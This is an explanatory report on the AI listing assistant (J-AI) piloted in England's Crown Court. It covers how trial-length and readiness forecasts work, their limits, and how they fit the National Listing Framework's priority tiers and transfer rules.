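Scheduling operations is like listing trials up to a point. An operation needs a theatre, a surgeon and a patient at the same time, as a trial needs a courtroom, a judge and a defendant, and somebody has to guess how long each will take. But a hospital generally employs its surgeons and controls its theatres, while a Crown Court depends on independent barristers, a separate prosecution service and a contractor that brings prisoners from jail. Its trials also often crack on the day. Good results in hospitals would be a reason to test the idea in courts, but they would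 not show how much courtroom time it could save.

### Common Platform's delays and losses

Common Platform is the criminal courts' closest precedent for a national system, and it had a difficult history. Work on it began in 2012, according to UKAuthority's *Common Platform now live in all criminal courts*. By 2019 its cost stood at £270 million. The plan in 2020 was for a few courts to test it from September, starting in Derby, and for the rest to follow over 12 months, according to *Common Platform system tested in criminal courts*.

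HMCTS paused the rollout in the summer of 2021. The ministry's 2020/21 accounts recorded a loss of £18.35 million on the system, which senior officials told MPs was a consequence of reform projects that run for years, the Law Society Gazette reported. In November 2022, more than two years after testing began, 76% of criminal courts were using the system, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023).

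The delay affected the wider court reform programme, because HMCTS expected Common Platform to deliver a quarter of the programme's gross benefits. The agency had aimed to finish all its reform projects by March 2023, with nine months in reserve, but later extended the programme to March 2025. PublicTechnology reported that the ministry recorded a £5.6 million loss after scrapping some of Common Platform's functions.

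These sums paid for a complete case management system, so they are a poor guide to what J-AI will cost. A two-court pilot that leaves existing systems in place is also much easier to stop. Difficulties are more likely in a national rollout, when the tool would need comparable information from every Crown Court centre, including those that measure trial length differently.

HMCTS admitted "initially focusing too heavily on technical solutions rather than user experience" with Common Platform. During the pandemic, staff had to run two systems at once in working courtrooms. The Crown Prosecution Service was supposed to become a direct part of Common Platform, but kept its own case management system, which exchanges data with it. A listing tool could run into both problems. Listing officers would probably keep using their spreadsheets until they trusted the new tool, which would mean extra work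 at first, and some of the information needed to tell whether a trial is ready would still be in the prosecution's system.

ListAssist is a more encouraging precedent. HMCTS introduced it in every civil and family court and tribunal within about four years of the Oxford pilot. At that pace, a tool whose pilot was under way in February 2026 would reach the whole Crown Court by around 2030. The rollout might be faster because the Crown Court has fewer sites, but its trials are harder to schedule than the routine hearings that ListAssist handles automatically.

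## What the assistant is meant to do, and how such predictions work

In his February speech, Lammy said J-AI would flag cases that may need court action to progress, estimate how much time each case needs, and identify opportunities to list additional cases. The Ministry of Justice's court reform website calls it the AI Listing Assistant and says it will help with "smarter case scheduling" and with identifying delays earlier.

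Two days after the speech, Baroness Carr described a closely related use at a conference of the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, a body of judges and criminal justice agencies. The Law Gazette reported her hope that courtroom data, combined with judges' expertise, could help predict which trials will run over or under schedule and which may be ineffective. The third job Lammy described depends on predictions like these, because a court needs some idea of whether the trials already listed will go ahead before it can tell whether it has room for another.

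Lammy said J-AI would process all the information available to the judiciary. That could mean a few fields from each case record or every document in the case. The most likely inputs are the facts courts have to record anyway. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary expects courts to be able to identify a trial's priority tier, type of date, time estimate, custody position, readiness and outcome, along with the reason if the trial did not go ahead.

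### Learning from past cases

Lammy did not explain the method, but most forecasting software of this kind is built from several years of finished cases. For each case, developers record the outcome and what the court knew when it set the date, such as the charge, the number of defendants and witnesses, and the lawyers' time estimate. A statistical model then finds which facts tended to go with which outcomes and applies those patterns to new cases.

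The simplest method is to count the outcomes of similar trials. Suppose the records contain 200 trials like the dangerous driving case, each with one defendant on bail, two civilian witnesses and an interpreter. If 90 of them started on the day, 70 cracked and 40 were ineffective, the forecast for the driver's trial is a 45% chance of starting, a 35% chance of cracking and a 20% chance of being ineffective. The lengths of the 90 trials that started give a range for how long his would take. Real models estimate how much each fact shifts the chances, so they can also learn from cases that are similar in only some respects.

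Developers have to leave out anything the court learned after setting the trial date. For example, the record of a finished trial may show that six witnesses gave evidence when the court had expected nine. A model trained on the actual number of witnesses would look accurate in testing but do worse in use, because nobody knows that number when setting the date. Developers also need to test the model on cases they did not use to build it, preferably more recent ones, since courts will use it on future cases.

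A useful forecast is also calibrated, which means that its percentages match what happens. Of all the trials given a 90% chance of starting, about 90 in 100 should start. The forecast also has to predict a trial's length better than the lawyers' own estimate does, and predict whether the trial will start better than staff already can from what they learn at the Case Progression Meeting and their long experience of the local lawyers.

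The new listing rules make the older records harder to use. Some time estimates from before October 2026 left out the jury's deliberations, so they are not directly comparable with newer ones. Courts also did not have the current priority tiers before then. They don't have to go back and assign a tier to every existing case, but a case without one gets it when it next comes before a judge. For some time, few finished trials will have a recorded tier for a model to learn from.

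### Flagging cases that need court action

To find cases with problems, the software would need data on which deadlines the parties have missed, whether they have filed their Certificates of Trial Readiness, whether someone has booked the interpreter, and when any custody time limit expires. It would then list these cases, ideally with a reason beside each. A listing officer could chase the missing item or raise it at the Case Progression Meeting. If the problem needed a decision, the officer could refer the case to a judge, who might order the prosecution to serve its late evidence.

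Much of this needs no AI. A simple rule can flag any trial scheduled after the custody time limit expires. A model trained on past cases would also flag trials in which nothing is overdue but the circumstances resemble those of earlier failures.

Such a model will miss some failures and raise false alarms. Suppose a court has 100 trials coming up and 25 of them will be ineffective, which is close to the national rate. The tool flags 30 trials, of which 15 would fail. By checking those 30, staff would find about twice as many failures as they would by checking 30 at random. The tool misses the other ten failures, which make up one in seven of the unflagged trials, so staff who assumed that unflagged trials were safe would regularly be wrong.

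The tool can also only flag problems that appear in its data. If the prosecution's system shows that a witness has moved abroad but the court's system does not, the tool will miss the problem. Some of the most common causes of failure, such as a barrister who doesn't turn up, may not appear in any data until the morning of the trial.

Successful flags can also distort the data used to retrain the model. If a flag prompts staff to book the driver's interpreter and his trial starts on time, the record will show an effective trial. A model later retrained on many such records would predict that trials with no interpreter booked three weeks beforehand will usually go ahead, and it would stop flagging them. To prevent this, HMCTS would have to record each flag and what staff did about it.

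### Estimating how long a trial will take

This is the only function that the UK Parliament statement describes in detail. The judiciary's guidance to listing officers lists factors that can make a time estimate out of date, and these are likely inputs. The number of defendants or witnesses may change, and so may the amount of expert evidence or legal argument. Interpreters and intermediaries add time, and so can special measures, which are arrangements that help vulnerable witnesses give evidence, including cross-examination recorded before the trial.

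A listing officer could use the tool's forecast to compare the recorded estimate with what happened in similar cases. If the lawyers say three days and similar trials usually took five, the officer has a reason to ask them about the difference or raise it with the judge.

A range is much more useful than a single number. Suppose that, of 100 past trials like the driver's, 20 took two days, 45 took three, 20 took four, 10 took five and 5 took eight. A tool that gave only one figure would probably give three days, which is both the most common length and the median, but 35 of the 100 trials took longer. With the full range, the court can see how often a listing of any given length would have been too short or too long.

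| Days set aside | Chance of an overrun | Average days left unused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.7 |

Setting aside a fourth day cuts the risk of an overrun by more than half, but on average leaves most of the extra day unused. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the next trial in that courtroom. A fourth day may be justified if that trial has a witness flying in from abroad, but three may be enough if it has a Flexible Date and could wait until later in the week.

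Two trials can also have the same estimate but very different risks of running over. For example, another three-day trial might depend mostly on CCTV, with only 5 of 100 similar trials having run over. With a single estimate, it would look the same as the driver's trial. With ranges, the listing officer can schedule a trial that must start on time after the CCTV trial, which is less likely to run over.

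The risk of overrunning builds up over a series of trials. If a courtroom has three trials in a row, each with a 35% chance of overrunning, the chance that none of them does is about 27% (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). Trials that finish early don't fully make up for this, because the next trial's witnesses will usually have been told to come on a later day.

The lengths of past trials are an imperfect guide to how long a new one needs. Lawyers and judges may pace a trial to fit the time available, in which case the records partly reflect earlier listing decisions. If a court has always allowed four days for a certain kind of case, a model trained on its records may recommend four days even if three would be enough.

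### Finding room for additional cases

Some opportunities to list another case are simply gaps in the diary. If the court vacates a trial two weeks before it is due to start, software that can read the diary could suggest other trials that are ready and short enough to fit the slot. This depends more on good records than on prediction. The listing officer would still have to check that the lawyers and witnesses could come at short notice.

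Other opportunities depend on a listed trial not going ahead. When a court lists more than one trial for the same slot, it must consider how likely each case is to resolve or become ineffective, and how the people involved would be affected if the court did not reach their trial. A forecast helps the court judge the likelihood, but it does not show how a wasted day would affect a particular witness.

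The earlier example of two trials listed for one courtroom shows how much a good forecast could help. When each trial has a 50% chance of being ready, the room is idle 25% of the time and the court turns a trial away 25% of the time. If the tool correctly predicts that one trial has a 90% chance of being ready and the other only 10%, the room is idle 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9) and the court turns a trial away 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1).

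| Chance that each trial is ready | Room idle | Court turns a trial away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% and 30% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 90%, listed alone | 10% | 0% |

The forecast helps staff choose better pairs of trials, but it does not make any trial more likely to be ready. On average, one trial a day is ready in each of the first three rows. Suppose that half of a court's trials have a 90% chance of being ready and half have a 10% chance, but staff can't tell which are which. If they pair trials blindly, they will sometimes put two strong trials together and turn one away, and sometimes put two weak ones together and have an empty room. Over 200 days, they start 150 trials and turn away 50, the same as if every trial had a 50% chance. If they can always pair a strong trial with a weak one, they start 182 and turn away 18.

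This is close to the best a court could hope for. Experienced listing officers already have a fair idea of which trials will collapse, so they don't pair trials blindly now. Few trials are likely to be as clear-cut as 90% or 10%, and at 70% and 30% most of the advantage disappears. The same happens if the tool is overconfident. If trials it rates at 90% are ready 70% of the time, and those it rates at 10% are ready 30% of the time, the court will expect the results in the third row but get those in the second.

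In the last row of the table, adding the weak trial as a backup fills the room on only one more day in 100. On nine days in 100, people who are ready for a trial come to court and are sent home. Many judges would think the gain too small to justify this. It might be better to list the strong trial alone and sort out whatever is holding up the weak one.

A trial can have a low chance of starting because the defendant will probably plead guilty. Listing that trial is still worthwhile, since the plea completes the case and takes up little court time. Listing a trial that will probably fail because a witness is missing has no such benefit. Both trials might have a 10% chance of starting, so the tool would need to forecast cracked and ineffective trials separately. Even then, the judiciary warns staff in its guidance not to treat a case as certain to resolve unless they have clear and reliable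 information that it will.

### The tool announced in June, and Blitz courts

On 9 June 2026 the government again described an AI listing tool, in slightly different terms. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, judges were "already planning to use" a new tool that would help identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings.

Grouping similar hearings is the basis of what Lammy calls Blitz courts, which list many cases of the same kind over a short period. He said this helps everyone involved make decisions promptly, and that defendants who intend to plead guilty do so earlier. Judges decide whether to hold Blitz courts. In London, they were due to begin in April 2026 with assaults on emergency workers, which led to more than 2,000 prosecutions in the capital the year before. Drug possession and commercial burglary could follow.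 Courts elsewhere were already using the method. HMCTS's *Criminal courts building on progress rising to the challenge* (2026) mentions "drug case blitzes" in Liverpool, Manchester and Sheffield.

A tool that did what the June press release describes would be an obvious way to fill a Blitz court, though the release does not mention these courts. The software would search the open cases by charge, readiness and expected length, and produce a batch of, say, twelve short trials for assaults on emergency workers. A judge could approve the batch or remove cases from it. One prosecutor might then prepare several cases, and if a defendant pleaded guilty on the morning of the trial, the next case could be ready to take the slot.

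Cases with the same charge can be very different to try. One trial for assaulting a police officer may depend on a few minutes of body-worn video, while another needs five witnesses and a psychiatrist. Cases in a Blitz court also share a prosecutor, so several trials may fail at once if that prosecutor falls ill. A tool that selects cases because they are ready may tend to pick recent, simple ones, although Lammy wants Blitz courts to clear older cases.

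The press release does not name the tool, so it is unconfirmed whether this is J-AI. Lammy's list in February did not include grouping cases. The timing is also odd, because judges at two courts were already piloting J-AI in February, but in June they were only "planning" to use the new tool. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported that the technology announced in June was "yet to be developed", and included listing among its uses. The press release applies that description only to a set of AI legal assistants for research and case analysis, and treats the listing tool separately.

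In July, the Judiciary of England and Wales said that the Criminal Courts Improvement Group and HMCTS were looking into AI that could help judges and their listing officers decide on listing, and that the group was separately reviewing digital listing tools. It did not name J-AI either. The June tool may well be J-AI with a new function, since two separate AI listing tools for the same judges would be hard to justify, but that is a guess.

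### The NHS connection and the developer

Ministers have described J-AI's connection to the NHS in three ways. Lammy made the strongest claim, calling it "based on technology already being used in the NHS". Sackman told the February conference that it "harnesses technology and thinking that has become commonplace in our NHS". The written statement to MPs made the weakest claim, that the government was "learning from" NHS innovation and technology (Parallel Parliament, 2026; the original reads "leaning from").

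"Based on" suggests that J-AI's developers adapted an existing product, or at least its code, while "learning from" would be true even if they had only borrowed the idea of forecasting how long an appointment or operation will take. If they adapted a product, its record in hospitals would be some evidence of how reliable the software is, though the model would still need retraining on court data. If only the idea came from the NHS, that record is little evidence of J-AI's reliability.

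None of these statements names the NHS product. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit gives scheduling surgical teams as its example, so the most likely source is operating theatre software, though several systems could fit that description. *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (Digital Health News, April 2026) reported on a leaked memo about NHS England's plans to use more AI tools, including some for theatre scheduling, on a data platform supplied by the American company Palantir. The ministers' descriptions of J-AI do not mention the platform or Palantir, and the similar subject is not evidence of a connection.

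Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer of 9 March, said that HMCTS "is developing and piloting" AI support for listing. HMCTS is therefore responsible for the work, but it could be using its own staff, hiring a contractor or adapting something it has bought. Neither her answer nor Lammy's speech names a supplier, although Lammy was speaking at a Microsoft event and promised to work more closely with Microsoft and to pilot products from British start-ups. A working version of J-AI existed by the end of February, because Sackman told the conference that she had "had a play around" with it.

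HMCTS has also approached suppliers about replacing its Scheduling & Listing software, which staff use to set up court sessions and book hearings into them. That software is a general booking system, so the supplier chosen to replace it would not necessarily be involved with J-AI.

### Evidence from operating theatres in Leeds

PA Consulting developed scheduling software to help Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust make better use of its 68 operating theatres, which are spread across four hospitals. The trust had been missing national targets for treating patients within 18 weeks of referral, according to PA's *Using data to cut surgery waiting times*.

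PA reports that time lost to sessions finishing early fell by an average of 105 hours a month across the trust, and that overruns fell by 30 hours a month. As a result, the trust was forecasting 488 extra operations a year. If the tool covers all 68 theatres, that is about seven more operations a year and about an hour and a half less unused time a month for each theatre. The figures are at least consistent with one another, since 105 hours a month is enough for 488 operations a year at a little over two and a half hours each.

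Early finishes and overruns both fell, which is encouraging. A hospital can easily reduce overruns by allowing more time for every operation, but then more sessions finish early, just as setting aside a fourth day for the driver's trial leaves more days unused. Reducing both requires better estimates or better combinations of operations.

The evidence is fairly weak. PA built the tool and has an interest in its success. The figure of 488 operations is a forecast. The trust may also have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff or altering how it prepares patients. A stronger test would use the tool in randomly chosen theatres or weeks and compare them with the rest. Courts could test J-AI in the same way by giving listing officers its forecasts only in randomly chosen weeks.

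The gain in Leeds was also modest for each theatre, but it added up because the trust has so many. If J-AI had a similar effect, a single Crown Court centre might barely notice it, and HMCTS would need results from many courtrooms over many months to tell a real improvement from luck.

### Why trials are harder to predict than operations

A surgeon and a patient generally both want the operation to go ahead, but the two sides in a criminal trial often want different things, and a defendant may gain from delay. This affects the data as well as the outcome, because the parties supply much of the information a forecast would use. A defence team that wanted a later date could give a long estimate of the trial's length, knowing that long slots are harder to find. Comparing its estimate with similar past trials might expose this. But if lawyers worked out which facts moved the forecast, they could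 also adjust what they told the court, for example by asking for witnesses they did not expect to need.

A distant trial date also gives defendants less reason to plead guilty soon. The chance that a trial will crack therefore depends partly on when the court lists it, whereas the length of a hospital operation doesn't depend on its date.

As a result, acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the tool gives the driver a 70% chance of pleading guilty on the morning of his trial, so the court lists a second trial for the same slot. Under the new rules, the court must tell the parties clearly that their cases share the slot. The driver's lawyer now knows that the court may not reach the trial that day, so the driver may hold off pleading guilty. The 70% no longer applies to him, because it came from defendants who expected their trials to go ahead. Blitz courts could have the opposite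 effect. If they do bring guilty pleas forward, a model trained on ordinary lists will overestimate how many of their trials will start.

Long trials are hard for a model to predict because there are so few of them. A surgeon may perform the same operation hundreds of times, which gives a model plenty of examples. At the rate of April to June 2026, the Crown Court starts roughly 13,700 trials a year, or about 160 in each of its 84 buildings. If one in 50 lasted more than four weeks (an invented figure), each building would have about three examples a year, perhaps a fraud, a murder and a drugs conspiracy with nine defendants. Combining records from the whole country would give about 270 a year, but centres have measured trial length in different ways.

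Training a model only on records of completed trials can also make its estimates too short, because the records omit the slowest trials. If developers train it in June, for example, the records will not include a trial that began in January and is still running.

A good forecast would be most useful for these trials. If a three-month trial overruns by three weeks, it takes up 15 extra sitting days, enough for five trials like the driver's. A carefully built tool would give a very wide range for such a trial, perhaps ten to twenty weeks. That range would reflect the real uncertainty, but the listing officer would still have to decide when to book the next trial in that courtroom.

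## The national rules on which cases come first

Even if a court knew exactly how long every trial would take, it would still have to decide which to hear first. A courtroom with ten free days could hear one ten-day trial or five two-day trials. Software designed to complete as many cases as possible would always choose the five short trials, and the long one might wait for years. Software designed to clear the oldest cases first might choose the long trial instead. Either aim could be reasonable, but if the courts don't state an order of priority, the developers will in effect set one when they choose the program's aim.

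Until October 2026, the order in which cases were heard depended partly on the court. Lammy told MPs in March that many victims saw the differences as "a postcode lottery", according to Westminster Brief's *National Listing Framework* (2026). Liverpool Crown Court, for example, had its own arrangements for giving priority to domestic abuse trials and short drugs trials, which appear in its Resident Judge's guidance, Menary's *Consolidated Guidance Note* (2025). Courts also differed in what they meant by "floater" and "backer", terms for trials without a guaranteed courtroom, as Lady Justice Yip, the Senior Presiding Judge, explains in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026). A national tool could not have assumed that "floater" meant the same thing in every court's records.

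The Lady Chief Justice published the National Listing Framework on 6 July 2026 as a Practice Direction, which courts must follow. It took effect on 1 October and replaced the listing paragraphs of the 2023 directions and any local practices that conflicted with it. The judiciary added an overview and six guidance notes in September. The framework also covers the magistrates' courts, but practice there was already more consistent, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*.

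### The human impact of delay

Courts must now set a case's priority according to how much delay would affect the people involved and the fairness of the proceedings. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary calls this "the human impact of delay". To assess it, a judge considers six primary factors:

- how serious the offence is
- whether a defendant is in custody awaiting trial
- whether any victim, witness or defendant is a child, is otherwise vulnerable or needs special arrangements
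- how far delay would harm anyone's safety, wellbeing or recovery
- how far delay would damage the evidence
- anything else that would make the delay more harmful

The secondary factors include advance notice of trial dates, the availability of judges and advocates, and the efficient use of courtrooms. A scheduling tool for the Crown Court would therefore need a main aim other than maximising courtroom use, which is what such software would most naturally be built to do. When factors conflict, the court should ordinarily favour whichever would do most to reduce the harm from delay, unless the interests of justice require otherwise. None of the six primary factors has a stated weight, although a child defendant's welfare must be a primary consideration.

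### The seven priority tiers

At the plea and trial preparation hearing, the judge turns this assessment into a tier.

| Tier | Cases | Usual type of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or in which someone is so vulnerable that delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
| 2 | Cases with at least one of six features, described below | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from lay witnesses | Flexible |
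| 4 | Cases that rest only or mainly on documents or on evidence from police or other investigators, or that otherwise suit a shorter trial | Flexible |
| 5 | Cases for a High Court judge | Fixed |
| 6 | Cases on the Terrorism Cases List | Fixed |
| 7 | Cases on the Economic Crime List | Fixed |

A case belongs in Tier 2 if the evidence depends on what lay witnesses remember, if there is a serious risk that delay will damage the evidence, or if delay is likely to make it materially harder for a defendant or witness to take part. It also belongs there if a witness will probably have to travel from abroad, if the two sides are likely to dispute significant expert evidence, or if the trial is likely to last more than five days.

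A case that fits several tiers goes in the highest, but Tiers 5 to 7 override the rest. A terrorism case in which people died therefore goes in Tier 6, not Tier 1. The rules do not cover how Tiers 5 to 7 rank against the other four. No judge would put the terrorism case behind a routine drugs trial in Tier 4, but software that sorted cases only by tier number would.

Sexual offence cases are normally in Tier 2. They move up to Tier 1 only if someone involved meets the test of exceptional impact, and they can drop to Tier 3 or 4 if the evidence is mostly digital or delay is unlikely to harm a witness. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reported in *Making trials run on time* that Sackman welcomed the framework for "prioritising rape cases". But most rape cases will share their tier with fraud, burglary and assault trials that need more than five days.

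### Three invented cases

Imagine three trials, each with a three-day estimate, that are waiting for dates at the same court.

A lorry driver on bail is charged with causing death by careless driving, and the main evidence is dashcam footage. Her case is in Tier 1 because somebody died. The judge does not also have to find that delay would have an exceptional impact, because the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) applies that test only to vulnerability. Software could work out this tier from the charge alone.

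The second defendant is in prison awaiting trial for supplying drugs, and the evidence comes from two police officers and his phone. His case is in Tier 4. Custody is a primary factor, but it doesn't by itself move a case into a higher tier or entitle it to a Fixed Date. The court must still try to hold the trial before his custody time limit expires. If only eight weeks remain, his trial may need to come before the lorry driver's, although his case is three tiers lower.

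The third case is the dangerous driving case described earlier, in which the evidence depends on what two passers-by remember. On a literal reading, this puts the driver in Tier 2. But Tier 3 is meant for cases that need lay witnesses and in which delay would do less harm, and it would be almost empty if every case that relied on a witness's memory went into Tier 2. The guidance for judges supports the literal reading, because it says to apply the six features as written, not as examples of a general test of harm. The Practice Direction supports a narrower reading, because it describes Tier 2 as intended for cases in which delay is likely to have "a material adverse impact". Two careful judges could therefore place the driver in different tiers, one giving him a Fixed Date and the other a Flexible Date.

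The choice affects the whole court as well as the driver, because Flexible Dates are the main way to keep a courtroom busy when another trial collapses. If judges read Tier 2 broadly, most trials with civilian witnesses will have Fixed Dates, and listing officers will have fewer trials to move into the gaps.

Suppose the court has one three-day slot in June. If none of the three cases has a date yet, the lorry driver's case has the strongest claim, unless the custody time limit is close. If the drugs trial already has the slot, being in a higher tier doesn't entitle the lorry driver's case to take it. A judge would have to compare the effects of delay and the fairness of the proceedings in both cases, with no formula for doing so. The tiers also don't settle the order of two cases in the same tier, such as a rape trial and a burglary trial with a witness flying in from Spain.

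A case's priority can also change over time. If the court runs out of time for the dangerous driving trial, the judge who sets the new date must consider giving it higher priority or a Fixed Date. Delay beyond what the court expected at the first hearing is a reason to raise its priority, but no set number of months moves a case up a tier.

Resident Judges can also depart from the order by setting up Short Trial Courts for short cases that have a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial. These cases can get earlier dates than they would under the tiers. Blitz courts seem to fit this rule, so a tool that picked cases for them would not be following the tiers strictly.

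### How certain a date has to be

Each tier has a usual type of date, but a judge can choose the other type if, for example, it would bring the trial forward materially. A complainant in a Tier 2 case might well prefer a Flexible Date in March to a Fixed Date in November.

For a Fixed Date, the court needs "a high level of confidence" that a judge and courtroom will be free. The rules don't define this as a percentage, and a tool would need one. In the earlier example of three trials in a row, each with a 35% chance of overrunning, the chance that none overran was only about 27%. A fourth trial in that courtroom could hardly have a Fixed Date unless the court had a spare room. But if a tool estimated an 85% chance that a judge and courtroom would be free, some judges would call that high confidence and others wouldn't. HMCTS or the judiciary would have to choose a threshold, or let each court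 choose its own.

Each Crown Court centre must also decide whether to tie its Flexible Dates to a named day or a longer period. It records this choice in a Court Listing Plan, along with how it divides its capacity between tiers and types of work. The Law Society Gazette reported that courts have until April 2027 to submit drafts, and the final versions are due three months later. Until then, anyone building a national tool has no complete set of local rules to put into it.

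### The weeks before a trial

Much of the useful checking happens at the Case Progression Meeting, between the Advance List at four weeks and the Firm List at two. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Case Progression Meetings* (2026), if the prosecutor or the Witness Care Unit can't attend, they should report on each case in writing beforehand. The defence does not have to attend, but the meeting must consider anything it sends in.

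At the meeting, staff check each trial's estimate, custody time limit, witnesses, judge and courtroom. They should also give each Flexible Date trial a specific starting day if they can. The meeting has no judicial powers, so even if both sides agree, it cannot change a tier, take a trial out of the list or switch a Fixed Date to a Flexible one.

It also prompts the prosecutor to decide whether to tell witnesses to come. If the prosecutor calls them for a trial that does not go ahead, they lose a day and go through the anxiety for nothing. If the prosecutor stands them down and the trial turns out to be possible, the court may lose the trial. A forecast of whether a trial will start could help, but a 40% chance would still leave the prosecutor with a hard choice.

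A tool that flagged doubtful trials would be most useful just before this meeting, as long as it also showed where information was missing. If nobody has recorded whether the driver's interpreter is available, the software should show that as unknown, so that staff don't assume there is no problem.

### Trial estimates can change a case's priority

Lawyers must give trial estimates in days, half days or hours, and a judge reviews them at every hearing before the trial. The estimate must not include spare time for convenience, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026), and judges should not round it to fit the diary.

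The estimate can also affect priority, because a trial of more than five days goes into Tier 2. Suppose lawyers expect a trial based on police evidence to take four and a half days, plus one day for the jury to deliberate. The old Manchester convention left out deliberation, so the estimate would have been four and a half days. Now it is five and a half, which moves the case from Tier 4 to Tier 2 and from a Flexible Date to a Fixed one. Lawyers who want a firm date therefore have a reason to estimate six days instead of five.

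J-AI could have the same effect. In March 2026 HMCTS told the lawyers' professional bodies about a machine learning tool to predict how long trials will take and identify risk factors, according to HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026). The summary doesn't name J-AI, but it mentions pilot work with Isleworth and Preston, so this is very probably the same tool. The tool belongs to a programme that HMCTS set up in late 2025 to support the framework. If it forecast six days for a trial that the lawyers had estimated at four, and the judge agreed, the case could move up to Tier 2, so the tool would have some influence on which cases come first even though it only estimates length.

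The judiciary does not want standard estimates for particular types of case, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Resident Judges* (2026). A forecast based on similar past trials would become close to a standard estimate if courts adopted it routinely. Using forecasts to pick out estimates that a judge should question would be safer. It would also help Resident Judges spot patterns of inaccurate estimates, which is another of their tasks.

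### Moving trials between courts

Leveson wanted courts to transfer cases more often to use spare capacity. In recommendation 97 he proposed letting the Resident Judges of the two courts agree a transfer without going to more senior judges. The framework adopts this for most cases.

The approval needed depends on the tier, the class of offence and whether the trial is moving to another circuit. Class 1 covers the most serious offences, such as murder, and most cases involving a death.

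| Transfer for trial | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Same circuit, Tier 3 or 4, not Class 1 | Listing staff at both courts |
| Same circuit, Tier 1 or 2, not Class 1 | Both Resident Judges |
| Same circuit, Class 1 | Both Resident Judges and a Presiding Judge |
| Different circuit, not Class 1 | Both Resident Judges |
| Different circuit, Class 1 | Presiding Judges of both circuits and the relevant HMCTS delivery directors |

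Most of this would be easy to program, but the rule requiring approval to move a Tier 1 case needs clarifying. Another paragraph allows a listing officer to move a trial to a different court on the same circuit if its own court can't fit it in, and doesn't mention tiers. Judges would probably read the two rules together and still require approval for a Tier 1 case, but a developer would have to confirm this.

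Courts can also organise listing by region so that several centres share their courtrooms, which can allow more trials to start, as the earlier pooling example showed. But a free courtroom elsewhere does not by itself justify a transfer, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Presiding Judges* (2026). The court must also consider how far people would have to travel, whether they are vulnerable and whether the advocates can continue. A program could calculate the journey from a witness's home, but someone would have to enter the fact that the witness cares for a parent and has to be back by four.

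### Recommendation 92 and the missing weights

In recommendation 92, Leveson asked senior judges for consistent terms and principles, and a scheme for ranking cases. The scheme was to have "a definitive list of relevant factors" and an objective weight for each. He also wanted the whole design to be easy to turn into a digital tool.

The judges supplied the common terms and principles. Their list of factors is not quite definitive, since the sixth primary factor is anything else that makes delay more harmful. They gave no weights beyond dividing the factors into primary and secondary. The Judiciary of England and Wales did not mention weights in its reply to Leveson on 17 July.

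With weights, a court might give a case four points for a child witness, three for custody and two for evidence at risk, then hear the cases with the most points first. Anyone could check the sum, and the same facts would produce the same score in Preston and Isleworth. But the points would hide differences that judges care about. A child who has already recorded all her evidence would add the same four points as one who still has to face cross-examination and can't start therapy until it is over. Lawyers would also have a reason to claim every label that earns points.

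The judges have not explained why they left the weights out, but Yip's overview suggests a reason. She writes that another six months may make little difference to one person and seriously affect another. Under the guidance for lawyers, they should likewise explain why delay would harm a witness instead of relying on labels. This is a fair argument against letting a points system decide the order by itself, but a weaker one against publishing rough weights that a judge could depart from. Such weights would at least have helped to order two cases in the same tier.

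### How much of the framework software could apply

| Rule | Could software apply it? |
|---|---|
| A case involving a death goes in Tier 1, unless Tiers 5 to 7 apply | Yes |
| Each tier has a usual type of date | Yes, as a default |
| Certain people must approve a transfer | Yes |
| A trial the court did not reach goes back to a judge | Yes |
| A Fixed Date needs a high level of confidence | Only with an agreed percentage |
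| Several trials may share a slot where appropriate | Only with an agreed limit on the risk |
| Exceptional impact puts a vulnerable person's case in Tier 1 | No |
| A judge may move one trial to make room for another | No |

The framework therefore suits software that checks a schedule much better than software that writes one. A checking tool could take the judge's tier as given and warn staff when a Tier 2 case has no Fixed Date, when an estimate has grown past five days or when a transfer lacks an approval. It should present the missing Fixed Date as a query, because the judge may have chosen a Flexible Date deliberately. The Senior Presiding Judge can also order lawyers to supply listing information as structured data, in a set form and by a set time. This power may be the most useful part of the framework for a developer, since it could give every court's records the same fields.

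The harder rules are difficult to program for different reasons. Overlisting is difficult because the rules do not set how many wasted journeys are acceptable to keep one courtroom busy. Senior judges could set a figure. They have already warned, in the guidance for Presiding Judges, against listing more than a court can realistically hear just to improve its utilisation figures.

A number would not help much with exceptional impact or with moving one trial for another, because both depend on facts about particular people that may not be in any database. Developers could train a model on the tiers that judges choose. But judges do not have to record their reasons in every case, so the data would show that a case went into Tier 1 but not necessarily why. If judges in Leeds and Bristol read Tier 2 differently, the model would also learn that inconsistency.

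Yip writes that the framework "does not reduce judicial decision-making to an administrative or automated process". J-AI as HMCTS described it in March is compatible with this, because predicting a trial's length doesn't require ranking cases. However, the Justice AI Unit's idea of software that continually rebuilds the schedule would require decisions that the framework leaves to judges.

### What practitioners think

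Two days after the new rules were published, barristers at Pump Court argued in *Making trials run on time* (2026) that a Flexible Date is in substance still a floating trial. Courts can no longer use the word "floater", but people in Tier 3 and Tier 4 cases may still not know which day their trial will start until shortly before it. Sackman's claim that the reforms were "ending the uncertainty of floating trials" was therefore too generous. The judiciary argues that a common vocabulary lets everyone know what a listing means. Pump Court accepted that practice would become more uniform and that the waiting period could no longer exceed a week. It also welcomed the rule that if the court does not reach a Flexible Date trial, the trial should get a Fixed Date next time, so that people are not moved from list to list.

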